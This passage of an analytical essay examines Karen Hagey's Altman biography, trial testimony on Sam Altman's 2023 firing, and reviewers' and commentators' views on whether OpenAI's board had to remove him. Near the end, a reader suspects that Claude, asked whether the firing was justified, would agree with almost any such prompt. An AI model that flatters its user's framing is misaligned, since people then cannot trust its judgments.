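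The exhibits did not clarify Mira Murati's position. According to the subheading of *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), her "receipts" mostly "confuse her own story". During his few days out of office, Altman texted her to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." At the least, she was keeping him informed while the board was trying to do without him.

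Reuters reports that Sutskever testified he had discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time", a detail missing from the retellings of Hagey's account. If his memory is correct, Murati was talking about removing Altman well before Toner approached her. That would make her more of an instigator than Hagey's sequence of events suggests, though his testimony is the only evidence for this.

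Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with his concerns, and that what followed concerned "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". In their live notes, Field and Lopatto gave the OpenAI Startup Fund as the primary reason, but a summary typed in the courtroom is weaker evidence than Toner's own words. She repeated her complaint about ChatGPT's launch, but said it had not surprised her because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things".

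Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT launched, gave some support to the complaint about it. She testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern at the lack of communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally. Zilis is close to Musk, and his lawyers represented her. But she had left the board months before the firing, so she did not have that decision to defend, and she sent Altman a kind message afterward.

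Toner acknowledged under questioning that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, pulled either man's personnel file, or consulted Microsoft and the other investors. WilmerHale had criticised the board for much the same omissions. Her answers and Sutskever's deposition together show that neither Sutskever, who wrote the memo, nor the directors who read it put its allegations to Altman before the vote.

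Her evidence also bears on how much a skipped safety review mattered. She said the deployment safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests that its reviews were not very rigorous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, took a stricter view. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a nonprofit board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). His opinion depends on that assumption, and Sutskever, who had made the accusation to the board, did not know whether the review had taken place.

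McCauley sorted the directors' worries into "buckets": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and the concerns of senior leaders. She testified that others at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty, a broader charge than the incidents Hagey describes. She also said directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees after the firing to tell them "There's been an evil coup." That was hearsay, but it suggests that the directors' silence was only part of why staff turned on them. Reuters reports that Sutskever had avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's offer to take in Altman and his colleagues.

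Altman rejected the accusations in general terms. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal", as Quartz (2026) reports, and said the directors had given him little justification. When Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as having testified that Altman lied to or misled them, he replied that he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. He attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He and OpenAI had been giving a similar explanation since 2023.

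Bloomberg reports that Altman confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Molo pointed out that Altman had not mentioned this when he told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and had recused himself where appropriate. The Y Combinator holding is a better reason than the Startup Fund to doubt that his denials of a financial interest were complete.

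### What the verdict decided

The jury took two hours to reject Musk's claims on 18 May 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the nine jurors found he had sued after the three-year limit had passed, and that they did not rule on the merits. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk promised to appeal.

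The verdict therefore decided nothing about the firing. A ruling on the merits might not have either, because the case was about OpenAI's obligations as a charity and what Musk had been promised. Michigan Public (2026) quotes the judge as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", but that finding concerned when Musk should have sued, not whether Altman had misled his board or whether the witnesses who said so were credible.

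### The New Yorker and Karen Hao

In April 2026, a few weeks before the trial, The New Yorker published Ronan Farrow's investigation of Altman, which describes about 70 pages of memos by Sutskever on Altman and Brockman. That total is consistent with Sutskever's deposition, in which the memo on Altman runs to 52 pages and Sutskever confirms there was a separate one on Brockman. Musk's lawyers were still complaining in October 2025 that they had not received the Brockman memo.

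The investigation supports Hagey's account of what Sutskever gave the directors. It does not independently confirm the incidents, because the memos relied so heavily on Murati. It adds more about the aftermath of the vote, including that WilmerHale produced no written report. Zilis was also troubled by how the firm's review was handled. She testified that she was concerned "more than anything else" that the public had not heard from the investigators what really happened.

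Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI* without OpenAI's cooperation, also reports that Sutskever and Murati took their complaints about Altman to the independent directors. She gives more weight to their fears about what he might do with artificial general intelligence. In her account, Sutskever told the directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button". This fear is hard to find in the retellings of Hagey's excerpt, where Sutskever's complaints concern lies and office politics. In his testimony in Oakland, Sutskever connected Altman's conduct to safety. Reuters quotes him as saying that the conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he included the creation of safe artificial general intelligence among those goals.

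The agreement between Hagey, Hao, The New Yorker and the trial witnesses is weaker evidence than the number of accounts suggests, because they all depend on a handful of people and, directly or indirectly, on the same memos. The GPT-4 Turbo allegation goes back to Murati each time, the story about Pachocki to Sutskever, and the missing GPT-4 approvals to Toner and the paperwork she asked for. But these three did not protect one another under oath. Murati condemned the directors' process, and Sutskever criticised Toner's paper and opposed the merger she was willing to consider. By then they had little reason to keep up a shared story about Altman, yet each testified that he had been dishonest.

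## How reviewers received the book

The main reviews of *The Optimist* appeared in 2025, before Sutskever gave his deposition, and most were favourable. Book Marks, a website that collects and grades reviews, listed five. It rated four as raves (those in The New York Times, The Guardian, Kirkus and Publishers Weekly) and The New Yorker's as positive. Less enthusiastic reviews appeared elsewhere. Even reviewers who admired the book formed very different impressions of Altman.

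### Whether it settles why the board acted

Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, reviewed the book together with Hao's *Empire of AI* the day before both came out. He wrote that the two "finally put the matter to rest", and noted that Hao confirmed nearly everything in Hagey's account and often added to it. Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* called the book's explanation the most thorough so far. Mowshowitz thought Hagey had definitively answered most, but not all, of the important open questions. He took her account as confirmation of the reconstruction he had published at the time of the crisis.

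Farrow said in 2026 that a definitive understanding of the proof was still missing after Hagey's and Hao's work. He had his own investigation to promote, and he and Hashim disagreed less than it seems. Hashim was writing about why the directors lost confidence in Altman, while Farrow wanted to know how strong the evidence was that Altman had lied. Hashim described Altman as "savvy enough to never leave a fully-smoking gun on the table", so he did not think the books contained decisive proof either.

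In *On Sam Altman*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) complained that the chapters on OpenAI contained very little news for people who follow AI closely. He wrote this in August, four months after the Journal published the part about the firing, which may explain some of his disappointment.

Platformer also asked whether it would have mattered if people had known all this in November 2023. Mowshowitz thinks it would have, because he blames the directors' silence for Murati's change of sides and the staff's support for Altman. Hagey's reporting on the planned share sale gives some reason to doubt this, because the employees' money was at stake either way. By 2025 the question no longer had practical importance. One of Mowshowitz's readers found it depressing that the press had worked out what happened only after most people had made up their minds.

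### Altman's cooperation

Two reviewers rejected the obvious suspicion that Hagey favoured Altman because he gave her interviews. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, called the book "no hagiography" in The New York Times. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* agreed, but also described the book as "what could be called the authorised version" and said that Hao's lack of access gave her book "more bite". Norton's page for Hagey's book quotes the magazine's statement that it is not a hagiography but omits the remark about an authorised version.

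Hashim thought Hagey was "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word", above all on OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. These barred departing employees from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing their equity. According to Hashim, Hao shows that Altman lied about this too. Hashim's complaint is compatible with the praise from Wu and The Economist, because a book can be critical overall and still go easy on its subject in places. The agreements may also have affected Hagey's reporting, since former employees bound by them could not safely criticise OpenAI to a biographer.

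Any softening in Hagey's portrait of Altman should show in reviewers' impressions of him, which varied widely. Hashim saw a leader with "a concerning habit of dishonesty, deception, and manipulation". Publishers Weekly saw "the ultimate comeback kid" but added that Hagey does not gloss over his contradictions. Kirkus's starred review, which did not mention the firing, conceded only that Altman's life "isn't uncheckered" and found him far worthier of close attention than most tech giants.

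Reviewers were similarly split on Altman's dealings with Elon Musk. In a passage on Norton's page, Wu says the book shows how Altman "outfoxed his patron", using Musk's fears about AI to raise enormous sums while slowly making OpenAI his own. Publishers Weekly says Altman defeated Musk's attempted takeover by persuading board members that Musk would be too difficult to work with. Both reviewers could be right about the facts. Hagey seems to have reported the damaging material and let readers decide how much to hold it against Altman. That is fair to him, but it makes the book easy to read as a success story.

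### The life and the comparison with Hao

James Ball, in The Guardian, praised the book as skilful and "profoundly human", but called Altman "the great enigma at its core". Häggström made much the same observation and considered it a failing. He wants a biography to let him understand its subject from the inside, whether or not he admires the person, and he found Altman "an opaque and distant character throughout". He acknowledged that Altman might simply be like that, but suspected the book was at fault because the supporting characters seemed just as distant. He complained that Hagey stops about a dozen times to give a minor figure's birthplace and parents' occupations, details that never become relevant. He also found the childhood chapters cursory and the Loopt chapters full of venture capital jargon.

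Häggström most wanted to understand Altman's view of the danger that AI might destroy humanity. Altman spoke about it openly until the firing. In 2023 he warned of "lights out for all of us" and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, but after the firing he went quiet on the subject. Häggström wonders whether Altman had seen new evidence that the technology was safe or had realised that such talk was bad for business, but says the book does not answer this.

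Hashim, who much preferred the early chapters, points to Hagey's account of Loopt, Altman's earlier company. Loopt tracked its users' locations, which raised privacy fears. According to Hashim, Hagey shows that Altman talked about those fears to anyone who would listen, presented Loopt as the company that took them seriously, and offered it to lawmakers as a partner in writing regulation. Hashim sees a close resemblance to OpenAI's later lobbying. If Hashim is right, Altman had learned long before OpenAI that discussing a product's dangers could help to sell it. His fears about AI could still be sincere, but this gives one reason why he might talk about them less once doing so stopped being useful.

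Hashim and Häggström judged the book by different standards. Hashim praises Hagey for finding continuity in Altman's behaviour over decades, and a reporter can document behaviour by asking the people who saw it. Häggström wanted to learn about Altman's inner life, which depends much more on Altman, who often evaded Hagey's questions. Hashim's standard is more useful for a reader who mainly wants to understand the firing, because the directors also judged Altman by a pattern of conduct.

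Ian Haworth, reviewing the book for the Washington Free Beacon, called it "excellently researched" but thought that Altman, at 40, was too young for a biography. He felt that it read like an extension of Hagey's newspaper profile, padded with the usual stories about tech founders. He also mocked Ball for writing that Altman did not fit the usual mould because he was "short, slight, Jewish and gay". Haworth pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg is Jewish, that Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos are both five feet seven, and that Peter Thiel is gay. Haworth had ChatGPT write his closing paragraph, so its statement that Hagey "neither glorifies nor vilifies" should carry little weight as a reviewer's opinion.

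Haworth's objection applies better to the biography as a whole than to the part on the firing. The firing was over when Hagey wrote about it, and her sources would have remembered it less well ten years later. But the book came out too early to include the sworn testimony, which began to emerge within months of publication.

The New Yorker's reviewer, Benjamin Wallace-Wells, found Hagey's biography "more conventional than Hao's" but "quite compelling". Another reviewer, Hashim, clearly preferred Hagey's book. He thought it was tighter, at 368 pages to Hao's 496, and recommended it both as a life of Altman and as a short history of the past twenty years of the technology industry. He considered Hao's book the more damning of the two and her reporting "exemplary", especially on the Kenyan workers who suffered psychological trauma while labelling toxic text for OpenAI's filters, but he objected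 to her arguments. In his view, she dismisses artificial general intelligence because nobody can define intelligence, although most definitions of artificial general intelligence rest on what a system could do in the economy. He also accused her of dismissing catastrophic risks and found her comparisons with slavery distasteful.

Much of Hashim's case for ranking Hagey's book above Hao's is a disagreement with Hao about AI, and a reader who shares her views might well reverse the ranking. Hashim gives no reason to trust Hagey more than Hao on the firing. He says Hao often expands on Hagey's account, and he thinks Hao's account of the non-disparagement agreements is better.

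### Whether the board had to fire him

Mowshowitz treated the excerpt mainly as evidence in an argument about what the directors should have done. He admired it but objected to its opening with Thiel's warning at dinner. He thought this repeated a false story that Altman's allies had told from the start, in which "the safety people" tried to destroy the company. He accepted that the rest of the article contradicts that story, but he worried that the contrast between a pleasant dinner and the directors' "secret video meetings" would turn readers who stop early against the directors.

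Haworth's review suggests the worry was reasonable. Haworth begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI will kill everyone, borrows Thiel's phrase "black-pilled and Luddite" for people who fear AI, and presents the split between them and optimists like Altman as the basic division in the field. The review mentions the firing only in passing, as "chaotic". But some readers who did finish the article still disagreed with Mowshowitz. One commenter on his blog said it had made a factional conflict more convincing, since Altman had undermined the safety reviews in particular and had moved against Toner because of what she cared about. Mowshowitz allows that fears like Thiel's may have led Altman to mislead the board and try to remove Toner. If so, the dinner is more relevant than he says, though in Hagey's account Thiel's warning did not worry Altman.

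Mowshowitz argued that if the reported facts are true, any responsible board would have voted to remove Altman. In his view, either the directors had a fiduciary duty to fire him or they were "outright lying about what happened". Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and Mowshowitz considered this sufficient grounds by itself. He wrote that a chief executive who lies to directors about each other to gain control of the board should be fired "pretty much no matter what".

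The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine replied that the kind of company does matter. He agreed with Mowshowitz about normal, well-governed companies, but thought that at some others, including OpenAI and several of Musk's, the directors should respond to such a lie by apologising and saying "we'll see ourselves out". The serious point behind the joke is that a board can dismiss a chief executive only if the people who do the work and supply the money will accept the decision. Levine did not think the directors had been stupid. They believed they were supervising a nonprofit with a difficult and risky mission, which he called "a much weirder and more reasonable mistake" than confusing OpenAI with an ordinary public company.

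Fortune (2023) pointed out on the Monday after the firing that the directors had more power on paper than most boards, but Altman was back two days later. Still, a chief executive's popularity does not legally excuse a board from its duties. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes that Delaware courts judge nonprofit directors by standards developed for profit-making companies, citing *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Levine's reply therefore explains why the directors failed, but it does not show that they had no duty to act.

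Mowshowitz's argument also has a gap, because honest directors can still be wrong. Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, later admitted that he had not checked much of it. Even if every incident happened as reported, the directors could have questioned Altman, ordered a formal inquiry or insisted on new independent directors before deciding. WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal also counts against a duty to remove him. Mowshowitz later weakened his claim that one lie was enough. In *OpenAI #16*, discussing The New Yorker's investigation, he wrote that Altman's lies "in isolation, are not smoking guns" and that the pattern makes the case.

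He also pasted the article into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked whether, if the reporting was accurate, the firing was justified and necessary. Claude answered that from the board's perspective it appeared to be both, but that it was poorly carried out. A reader objected that a chatbot would agree with almost any prompt of that kind. The larger problem is that Claude had only the article, so its answer cannot show whether the article was right.

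Foley & Lardner suggest that OpenAI's structure and public promises may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty. A director could believe that Altman had lied and still think that removing him would wreck the organisation best placed to carry out OpenAI's mission. Sutskever came close to that position within days. The directors' duty therefore depended partly on what would happen after the vote. Levine's point about power helps Altman's side here, because a board that expects the staff to leave has a reason to look for another remedy first.

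It is less clear whether the directors should have expected that. Mowshowitz argues that Altman's position was weaker than it looked. He counts five of the nine directors at the start of 2023 as loyal to Altman, even without Sutskever, and says Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. He concludes that Altman won "because the opposition played badly". The count is debatable, since one of the three was Musk's associate Zilis. Still, Sutskever's testimony about waiting for a majority less friendly to Altman supports Mowshowitz's main point.

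Mowshowitz and Levine agree more about what came afterwards. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that Altman now effectively controlled OpenAI and that his old assurance that the board could fire him meant very little in practice. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Parmy Olson (2026) noted that a nonprofit board still controlled the company, but its new members were pressing for returns to investors. She saw little chance that they would dismiss Altman as their predecessors had.
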